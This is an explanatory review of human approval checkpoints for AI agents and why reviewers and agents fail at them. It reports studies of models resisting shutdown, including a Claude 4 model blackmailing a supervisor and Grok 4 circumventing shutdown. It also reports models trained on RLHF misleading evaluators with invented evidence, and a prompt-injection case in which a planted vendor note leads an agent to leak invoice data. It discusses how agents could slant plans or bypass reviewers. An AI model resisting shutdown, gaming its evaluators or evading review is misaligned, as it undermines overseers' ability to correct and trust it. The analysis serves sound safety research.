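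Better evidence that habits change over time comes from programmers who review code written by AI agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people on the code-sharing site GitHub through 11,429 reviews. They ordered the reviews by how many each person had already done. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the agents' proposals in the first tenth of reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, where they also left 22% fewer comments per review. The last tenth may come mostly from the busiest reviewers, so comparing each person's earlier and later reviews is safer. That comparison shows a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

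The agents may have improved during those seven months, in which case approving more and commenting less would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly, but they found that the proposals stayed about the same size and that approval of human programmers' work in the same projects fell over the same period. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does, but their data are also consistent with better code giving reviewers less to comment on.

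Some people turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed the agent's actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command, such as "python3 setup.py", without explaining what it would do to the files.

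Software that learns from past approvals can make this worse. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference, so a tool that treats it as permission to stop asking could turn a tired person's habit into a rule. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority.

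### Overseers who can refuse but don't

Over-reliance cannot explain every bad approval. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. About a third chose without AI advice. Another third had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from an AI that considered both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the second kind that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

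The warning did not change how closely people followed the advice. Participants slightly favored women when they chose alone, but favored men and Germans when the discriminatory AI advised them.

Yet they didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe them as averse to algorithms rather than subject to automation bias. Participants often overruled the AI, partly to suit their own preferences, but its bias still affected whom they chose, which suggests that skeptical reviewers may not be enough.

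In follow-up interviews, 13 professionals who volunteered said they represented their employer's point of view, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The sample is too small to measure how common this is, but it is a believable account of how formal authority fails. The professionals also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing that guidance, training decision-makers, and informing them about their own performance.

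The experiment's lesson about authority probably applies to approving plans too, although choosing between two applicants is much simpler than judging a plan, and nobody in the experiment had to stop an action that was about to happen. To make rejection a real option, the hospital could tell its records manager in writing that she may refuse any deletion, that her refusal stands until a named senior person overrules it, and that missing the savings target won't count against her.

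### What helps reviewers notice

Sometimes an approval request doesn't contain what the reviewer needs to know. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the tool is permitted and the file name is unremarkable, so even an attentive reviewer has no reason to refuse.

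*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a trial of four ways to present such requests. The 80 volunteers, 20 assigned to each version, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's rules.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
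|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| The details, the user's original rules and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organized around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

In the invoice example, the statement of the combined effect showed the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to check the plan against the user's rules.

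Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of the organized version over the plain log is uncertain. After adjustment, it had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, but the 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference, runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The volunteers also had good reason to be alert, because half of what they saw was unsafe. Someone who sees one dangerous request in a thousand would probably do worse with any of these screens. The better screens also took about twice as long to use as the short description, and volunteers found them much more demanding.

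The idea is still worth applying to plans. A plan to keep one copy of each scan and delete the rest could end with the sentence "After this, the hospital will have no backup of these scans." The records manager would no longer have to work that out from the folder names. Hossain and colleagues took their statements from software that records what the agent did, not from the agent's own account. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so some dangerous requests would arrive without a useful statement. Writing such statements for a plan is harder still, because a plan describes events that haven't happened yet.

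A reviewer's sense of having understood is a poor test of whether their approval is informed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, which participants had been told covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

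Participants who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference in time spent looking for the defect was smaller. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

When a hidden defect came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the researchers found no overall difference between defects that came before a visible failure and those that came after one. If the pattern is real, one trouble-free task is enough to undo most of the effect of seeing the agent fail.

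Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their earlier solutions had turned out. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since every participant got the feedback and there was no comparison group. But the result fits the EU Policy Lab's advice to give decision-makers data on their own performance. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest showing code reviewers their approval rates over time alongside the defects that later emerged. They also suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals, though they did not test any of these measures.

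Feedback of this kind normally comes only after something goes wrong. A hospital could provide it sooner by occasionally sending the records manager a plan with a deliberate flaw, such as a backup folder listed among the duplicates, and telling her afterward whether she caught it. The software would have to block the planted plan even if she approved it, since the studies suggest that she sometimes will.

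## Whether an agent has reason to wait for approval

Even an alert reviewer can't prevent harm if the agent acts without her approval. The first objection to approval requirements is that an agent built to achieve a goal has a reason to act without it. The argument assumes that the agent chooses actions by how much they advance its goal, that a refusal would leave the goal unmet, and that the agent can do something to prevent or get around a refusal. If all three assumptions hold, the agent has reason to skip the checkpoint, slant the plan to influence the reviewer, or act before anyone asks her.

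Suppose the hospital's agent cares only about the money saved. Deleting the duplicate scans is worth 100 to it, and it expects the records manager to refuse 30% of such plans. Waiting for her approval is therefore worth 70, while acting at once is worth 100. Even with no fear of being overruled, the agent would accept any cost below 30 to get around her.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, made the same argument about switching an agent off. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. An agent that maximizes a utility function, which is a numerical score for outcomes, can usually score higher by staying on. If it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it still has reason to resist, because switching to that goal would score badly under its current one. The agent has less reason to resist having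 a plan refused than being shut down, because it can usually propose another plan.

The first premise holds for an agent that compares the expected results of its options, but not for a simple script that halts because its next line of code is a halt command. Agents built on language models are harder to classify, because their training rewards both finishing tasks and following instructions, and nobody can predict which they will put first when the two conflict.

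Whether the second premise holds depends on the agent's goal. A refusal defeats the goal of cutting the storage bill, but if the goal is to cut the bill in a way the hospital would accept, a refusal is evidence that the plan would have failed anyway. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, so the fact that staying on would serve one of them doesn't show that it would serve them all together. Thorstad addresses a much narrower question, whether agents would resist a shutdown meant to prevent an existential catastrophe, but the point applies to refusal too. Anyone who expects an agent to resist refusal has to say what its goals are and how much weight each one has.

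The third premise requires that the agent be able to get around the approval step. Soares and colleagues note that it is easy to make a simple program shut down when someone presses a button, and that problems arise when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button or manipulating the people near it. Software that enforces the halt removes some of these options. Without permission to delete, the hospital's agent can't skip the checkpoint, but it still writes the plan that the records manager reads and could use it to manipulate the manager.

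### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies conditions under which an agent has a positive reason to wait. In its model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U may be positive or negative. The robot has only probabilities for the value of U. Its goal is to benefit the human, which is the main difference from the agent that cared only about money. It can act, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. Its third option is an approval checkpoint, in which it announces the action and waits for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

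A human who decides well allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the outcome is U or 0, whichever is larger. Before the robot knows her answer, the three options are therefore worth:

- acting: E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible
- switching off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

In every case, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average therefore can't be smaller than the average of either, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. The robot gains by asking for the same reason that anyone gains from free information before making a decision.

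Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that the files are duplicates, in which case the hospital's plan is worth +10, and a 0.1 probability that some are backups, in which case it is worth −50. Acting without approval has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. A perfect reviewer would approve the plan if the files are duplicates and reject it if some are backups, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

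Reviewers make mistakes. If the records manager gives the wrong answer at rate e, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 9(1 − e) − 5e, or 9 − 14e. Waiting is better than acting alone if she is wrong less than about 36% of the time.

| Reviewer | Value of waiting | Gain over acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 9 | 5 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Approves every good plan, stops 13.6% of bad ones | 4.68 | 0.68 |
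| Approves everything | 4 | 0 |
| Decides by coin toss | 2 | −2 |

Testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. A reviewer that inattentive also gives a well-meaning agent very little reason to submit its plans. The agent's gain of 0.68 from asking disappears if the reviewer also rejects more than about 7.6% of good plans, or if the delay reduces the payoff by more than 0.68. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the game's main results depend on human feedback being free, and in practice it never quite is.

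### Confident agents and fallible reviewers

An agent that is sure its plan is good has no reason to wait for approval, because a perfect reviewer would approve the plan anyway and an imperfect one might reject it. Suppose the hospital's agent puts the chance that its plan is good at 99% instead of 90%. By its own estimate, acting is now worth 9.4 and waiting for a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time is worth about 8.9, so it would act without waiting. If the true chance is still 90%, acting is worth only 4, while waiting is worth 7.6.

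Sometimes the confident agent is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. They also worked out how the agent's incentive to wait, written Δ, depends on its doubts and on the reviewer's skill. If its beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

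Here π′ is how quickly the reviewer's chance of approving rises as the plan gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is large when the agent is unsure and the reviewer can tell good plans from bad. The second is what the agent would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. Both terms are zero if the reviewer approves everything, as in the table. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

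An agent that doubts more than the evidence warrants is bad at picking which action to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the resulting loss grew faster when the agent had more actions to choose from. So although the formula might seem to favor agents that doubt everything, designers need an agent whose confidence matches how often it is right.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives a series of orders, learns from them what the human wants, and decides each time whether to obey. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human never errs. If the human does err, the robot does better by sometimes acting on what it has inferred instead of the order. The worse the human's orders are, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but it learns more slowly because bad orders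 are poor evidence of what the human wants.

That proof assumes the robot has an accurate model of the human. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out something the human cared about disobeyed more than it should have, while one whose model included irrelevant factors was more obedient. If the hospital's agent understands cost and speed but doesn't account for disaster recovery, it can explain the records manager's refusals only as mistakes, and it will learn to discount them.

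They advise erring on the side of obedience while such models remain imperfect. The worked example supports this for irreversible actions, because the hospital loses 50 if the agent wrongly overrides a refusal but only misses a gain of 10 if it wrongly accepts one.

### When the agent and the reviewer know different things

In the original game, the human also knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that an agent whose only goal is to help a perfectly rational person may still do better by sometimes not asking.

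Their example also involves deleting files. The user's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The agent's code for deleting the files is equally likely to be written for either version, and only the agent knows which. The table shows the value of running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
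| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. With version 1.0 the average result is −1, so she refuses. With version 2.0 it is +2, so she approves. Always waiting is therefore worth 1 on average. The agent does better if it asks only about the new code, which might crash her computer, and runs the old code without asking, since the worst result there is −1. That policy is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75, on average.

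Garber and colleagues proved that if the human knows everything the agent knows, an agent that always waits can do as well as any other. If the agent knows everything the human knows, the same is true of an agent that never waits. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can lead the agent to ask less often. In a second version of the example, the user at first sees only the first digit of her version number. Showing her the whole number raised the value of the best policy from 1 to 4/3, but under that policy the agent asked her less often.

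A written plan can fix this by letting the agent pass on what it knows. If the agent tells the user which type of code it has, she can approve the old code on version 1.0 and the new code on version 2.0, and refuse the other two combinations. Waiting is then worth (3 + 5)/4, or 2, which is more than the 1.75 from acting alone on the old code. Garber and colleagues show more generally that an agent able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer, meaning wait for the human's decision and abide by it, without loss.

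A plan short enough to read can't include everything, and partial communication doesn't always help. Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which adding one message to those the agent could send changed its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. They proved that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Even so, a plan should probably include the facts behind the agent's recommendation, such as when someone last opened each folder, as well as the steps it will take.

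### Learning enough to stop asking

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that if the agent had another source, it might disable its switch, gather the information and decide for itself. Suppose the hospital's agent could learn to tell good plans from bad ones 98% of the time by reading ten years of the records manager's emails. Acting on its own judgment would then be worth 8.72, compared with 7.6 for consulting a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time.

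Yudkowsky's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an agent uncertain about its goal defers to people because they know something about the goal that it doesn't. The agent would do even better to learn this from them and then pursue the goal itself, with no further reason to defer. If it can foresee reaching that point, it has a reason to avoid being shut down now.

This would do no harm if the agent ended up with the right goal. But someone has to choose the rule it uses to infer people's values from their behavior. If that rule is flawed, more evidence can lead the agent to the wrong goal, and it will then treat a refusal as an obstacle. Giving the agent doubts that no evidence can settle doesn't solve the problem, because once it expects to learn nothing more, it acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, much as it would with a fixed goal.

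Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper, debated this with Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that an agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero. If they left out the true goal but included one that was 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the benefit. He also pointed out that "keep observing" is an action, and that unless the agent was already certain of the answer, it would announce this action and wait for permission to take it.

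Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops asking when it expects no more useful evidence, which may happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule that anyone now knows how to write would end up far from human values. The two therefore disagree about whether an agent could misunderstand what people want in a way that people could no longer correct.

Russell's 99.9% measures the error by its results, but a small gap in an agent's model can have large effects. An agent that understood everything the hospital valued except its backups would have a nearly complete model and could still choose the worst available action. Yudkowsky's argument requires an agent that can learn a person's wishes in depth and also get around her refusals while it is still learning. The hospital's agent can read every email, but if it has no permission to delete, the scans stay until the records manager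 approves their deletion. This protection lasts only as long as the agent can't get around the software.

### Making approval the goal

In 2014, Christiano proposed giving the agent a goal that a refusal wouldn't obstruct. In this proposal, which appears on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, the agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A plan she would refuse gets a low rating, so the agent has no reason to want to carry it out. Christiano also expected errors to be mild. He thought careless ratings would lead to careless work, but not to the agent aggressively pursuing a distorted version of the overseer's goals.

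An agent that mostly predicts approval instead of asking for it doesn't provide a checkpoint on its own. Christiano therefore advised that when the stakes are high, the overseer should sometimes make the agent consult the real person even if it correctly knows what she wants, so that it also asks when it only thinks it knows. Requiring approval before the agent acts makes that consultation compulsory.

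The overseer's ratings also have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that the agent thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, when the overseer knows whether it will. If she gives 1 to whichever action turns out best and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the agent crosses. If she instead rates an unnecessary detour at 0.995, because excess caution does little harm, the detour has a higher expected rating than crossing and the agent takes it.

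Under this design, an action must look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. Christiano thought the most important open question was whether anyone could build a capable agent of this kind without some part of it pursuing goals of its own.

Yudkowsky also objected on Arbital that a powerful search for proposals people would approve may find one they would approve by mistake. Christiano replied that replacing most consultations with predictions adds a risk of catastrophe only where the predictions are wrong, and that a system hardly needs a subtle understanding of people to predict that they don't want to die. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since accurately predicting that someone will approve a plan doesn't help if they are wrong to approve it. Making approval the goal removes the agent's reason to bypass the reviewer,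 but it can favor plans that only look good to the reviewer.

### Training an agent to accept refusal

Another approach is to keep the agent's original goal and reward it for accepting a refusal. This reward is hard to set because it must equal the reward for completing an approved plan, or the agent has a reason to push for one answer. Suppose the hospital's agent earns 10 points for completing an approved plan. It gains by avoiding refusals if it earns 2 points for stopping after one, and by provoking them, perhaps by proposing something alarming, if it earns 15.

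Soares and colleagues proved a version of this for a shutdown button. Their five requirements are that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't prevent the press, doesn't cause it, ensures that any agents it builds also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal work. If the reward for shutting down is too small, the agent has reason to prevent the press, and if it is too large, the agent has reason to cause it. A fixed reward that avoids both problems stops doing so as soon as the agent's prospects change.

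They examined a technique called utility indifference, developed by Stuart Armstrong, that adjusts the reward automatically. When someone presses the button, the agent receives its score for shutting down properly plus a correction:

f = E[normal score if nobody presses] − E[shutdown score if someone presses]

The agent then expects the same total either way, so it won't give up anything to change the odds. At a checkpoint, this would remove its reason to deceive the records manager, but also its reason to put any effort into explaining the plan to her.

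Soares and colleagues found two more serious flaws. The agent wouldn't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make sure that the programs it launches can be stopped. It also gains by what they call "managing the news". Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. If it builds a device that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. Its expected score when the button isn't pressed is now 10, and the correction gives it the same 10 after tails. Whenever its work was going badly, an agent at a checkpoint could similarly submit a plan that nobody would approve.

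They also rejected penalties for deception, because an agent with a reason to mislead people would look for ways to do so that the definition of deception didn't cover. In 2015 they knew of no design that met all five requirements.

More recently, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained the indifference directly, in experiments that Thorstad discusses. They trained small agents to collect coins on a grid without preferring longer runs to shorter ones. The agents learned this almost perfectly and collected nearly as many coins as possible for any given length of run, but they passed up easy gains. In one of Thorstad's examples, there are two coins, and a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while an indifferent one is equally likely to press it or not. The more coins there are to collect in the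 extra time, the more the indifferent agent loses.

Thorstad thinks this trade-off may be unnecessary and suggests conditional preferences instead. A dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk prefers to eat it until his owner tells him to drop it, and then he prefers to drop it. An agent could likewise prefer to carry out its plan until someone refuses approval, and then prefer to stop. The refusal is also evidence that something is wrong with the plan, as in the off-switch game.

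This describes well what people want from an agent after a refusal, but not what they want before one. Until the records manager answers, an agent with only this preference still favors going ahead, so it may slant the plan or act early. To avoid this, the agent would also have to care about giving her a fair chance to refuse.

### How current models respond to being stopped

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that most leading models accept being stopped when their instructions are clear. In the test Thorstad considers most comprehensive, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown in most runs when they had no instruction to allow it. When explicitly told to allow it, two of them almost never resisted. The third, Grok 4,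 still resisted in most runs until the researchers told it that the instruction took priority over everything else.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting when told either how to comply or why they were being shut down. This fits the objection's first two premises better than it fits a survival instinct. The models had a task to finish and no reason to treat the shutdown as anything but an interruption.

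Thorstad cautions against drawing broad conclusions from one harmless task. Models have also resisted shutdown in other settings. In an experiment with fictional emails, a Claude 4 model threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless he canceled its shutdown. These tests measured whether models accept an interruption, which is not quite the same as waiting for approval of a plan or abiding by a refusal.

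These results support telling an agent plainly that a human's refusal overrides its task and explaining why, although Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs under the strongest wording.

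## What happens when plans are chosen because people approve them

An agent that always waits for approval can still do harm through the plans it submits. The records manager reads only one plan, which some process has already picked from all the plans the agent could have written. If that process favors plans that people approve, it will favor both good plans and plans whose faults are hard to see. This selection for approval doesn't require any intent to deceive. It can happen during training, when a model becomes more likely to write the kinds of plans that earned high ratings. It can also happen within a single task, if the agent drafts many plans and submits the one most likely to pass.

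### The exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky

In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated this in writing with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. Yudkowsky argued that a powerful search for ways to bring about some result is dangerous because of what it can find, regardless of how the search works internally. Ngo asked about a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at.

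Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose which plans to write down, and why passing its output through people should make it safer. If an AI designs a molecular machine, he said, it makes no obvious difference whether the AI sends the DNA sequence straight to a laboratory or a person reads the sequence and retypes it into an email.

The example works because someone retyping a DNA sequence has no idea what it will do. The records manager understands a list of folders much better, and she can refuse the plan. Human review adds safety to the extent that the reviewer can recognize a bad plan. This part of the argument therefore applies mainly to plans far beyond the reviewer's understanding. The question of how the system chooses its plans applies to simple plans too.

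Ngo replied that the visual part of the brain recognizes objects without pursuing a goal, and asked why a planner couldn't produce plans the same way. He expected Yudkowsky to answer that making a system very good at planning takes a lot of training, and that if the training consists of feedback on its plans, nothing ensures that the system learns to make good plans instead of plans that get good feedback. This is the most practical form of the worry for systems like today's, and researchers have since tested it.

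Yudkowsky restated the prediction as a search for whatever makes people press "approve", then set it aside. Even if training avoided that problem, he said, the system would still produce plans that steer the world toward some outcome when people follow them. He thought the danger came from what the plan does, regardless of who or what carries it out. For example, deleting the backups cuts the hospital's storage bill by the same amount whether a hostile agent, an honest agent or a consultant suggested it.

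An honest planner can produce a harmful plan when its goal leaves out something important, so a stronger search requires a better goal and a better reviewer. But a stronger search also finds better harmless plans, such as a more efficient way to compress scans, so the goal and the reviewer together don't necessarily have to fail.

Ngo then distinguished two kinds of system. The first receives a description of a situation, possibly an imaginary one, and returns a plan that would work there. The second pursues goals in the situation it is actually in. Yudkowsky conceded that the first, if anyone could build it, would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He doubted that ordinary training would produce it, since training a system on hypothetical problems doesn't guarantee that it cares only about those problems. A plan that would kill the system's operators in an imaginary situation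 might also kill them in the real one. Somebody could also give the planner a description of the real world.

This concession matters more for approval checkpoints than Yudkowsky's tone suggests. A planner of this kind, like Karnofsky's tool, would gain nothing by misleading its reader. It could still recommend deleting the backups, but it would have no reason to call them "redundant copies".

Ngo next suggested training a system to give only short, high-level plans, which might leave little room for anything harmful. Yudkowsky answered that the danger depends on how hard the plan was to think of. He could easily write a safe program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but nobody would need it. If a short plan is valuable because people couldn't have thought of it, the system had to understand a great deal to find it, and the plan may have effects people didn't intend.

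After a plan is approved, the agent usually fills in the details itself, so a shorter plan leaves more hidden from the people approving it. Short plans leave less room for hidden steps when people fill in the details instead.

Ngo also asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on influencing the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing molecular machines is lethal if it spends even 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never finished working out how. He is probably right about very capable systems, since one workable idea is enough. But influence can also be mild, such as a flattering summary, and in those cases spending less effort on it should do less damage.

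Ngo later proposed a better measure, comparing the extra reward a system gets from modeling people with the extra reward it gets from improving at its task. Yudkowsky doubted that this would settle the matter, because abilities extend beyond what training rewards. Human ancestors gained nothing from nuclear power, but the abilities that evolution favored in them for making tools and outwitting each other later enabled humans to build nuclear reactors. Ngo and Yudkowsky did not resolve this disagreement. Yudkowsky allowed that a system could in principle be superhuman at engineering without being superhuman at manipulating people, but he did not expect that by default.

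### The arithmetic of picking the best-looking plan

A simple model shows how selection misleads a reviewer even when the planner has no interest in her at all. Suppose each plan's apparent merit is its true merit plus an error:

apparent merit = true merit + error

True merit follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer's error has the same distribution and is independent of true merit. Apparent merit, the sum of the two, has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

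Half the variance in the plans' apparent merit comes from error, so apparent merit has a standard deviation 1.41 times that of true merit. The highest of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking of 1,000 plans therefore appears to be about 4.6 (3.24 × 1.41) standard deviations of true merit above the mean. On average, half of that is error, so the plan's true merit is about 2.3. A reviewer who saw true merit directly could have picked a plan worth about 3.2.

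The loss grows when plans are harder to judge. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of true merit, on average only a fifth of a plan's apparent merit is real. The best-looking of 1,000 plans then seems worth 7.2 but is worth about 1.4.

In this model, a larger search still helps. Choosing from 10,000 plans instead of 1,000 raises the winning plan's true merit from 2.3 to 2.7, although the reviewer's overestimate of that merit grows by the same amount. People who rely on approval can fairly cite this result, because moderate, well-behaved errors make selection for approval inefficient but not harmful.

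Rare, large errors can determine which plan is chosen. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is a trap that looks worth 10 but is really worth −10. In the hospital, a trap might save an extraordinary amount of money by deleting the only good backup of the archive. Whenever the search includes a trap, the trap is chosen, because no ordinary plan looks nearly as good.

| Plans searched | Winner's true merit with ordinary errors only | Chance that the search includes a trap | Winner's average true merit once traps are possible |
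|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | −5.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | −10 |

With these made-up numbers, it is best to search about 25 plans, and each plan beyond that does more harm than good on average. If a reviewer reads one plan at random, the chance that it is a trap is 0.1%, but if the same reviewer reads the best-looking of 1,000, the chance is 63%. Testing her judgment on randomly chosen plans would therefore greatly overstate how safe it is to rely on her when an agent selects the plans.

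This is the strongest version of Yudkowsky's point about powerful search, and it requires neither malice nor superhuman intelligence. But it depends on traps that look better than any honest plan. Traps are chosen less often if they look good but not exceptional, or if the reviewer distrusts plans that promise far more than usual.

An agent can also search for a plan that will be approved by resubmitting one that was refused. Suppose the records manager wrongly approves a certain kind of bad plan 10% of the time. If the agent rewords the plan after each refusal and her errors are independent, the chance that she approves one of the first ten versions is 65%. In practice she would remember the earlier versions, but if a different colleague reviewed each one, none of them would know about the earlier refusals. An approval system should therefore show the reviewer what others have already refused.

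### What training on approval has produced

The model above is based on the assumptions that people make errors in judgment and that the search finds those errors. Experiments show that ordinary training does find them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a second model to imitate people's ratings, then train the main model to produce whatever the second one scores highly.

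They tested two small language models before and after this training. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 paid readers had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote short programs, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. After training, the answers and programs were barely more accurate, but people approved more of them.

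| Task and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings from the same kind of task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model argued for wrong answers more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and the reader cited them as a reason for agreeing. The programming model's wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every one of the three to five tests that a student wrote. One passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the model had written a wrong program for the same problem that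 passed 58.3%, and its flaw was easier to see.

The student evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of apparent correctness. These models got better at the tasks, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This comparison is the most useful part of the study because it traces the problem to what the training rewarded.

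The percentages are now mostly of historical interest, because both models were tiny by current standards, at about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were tight. The programming model was also trained to pass the two easiest tests, not on human ratings. The researchers chose this substitute because the students tended to write a few simple tests themselves. It matched the students' judgments nearly as well as the students matched each other, so the result still shows what happens when a model learns to satisfy a hurried check.

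Researchers have more recently studied whether models learn a general habit of pleasing whatever scores them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, from several points in one training run. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Its purpose was to make the model more capable, and it included no safety training.

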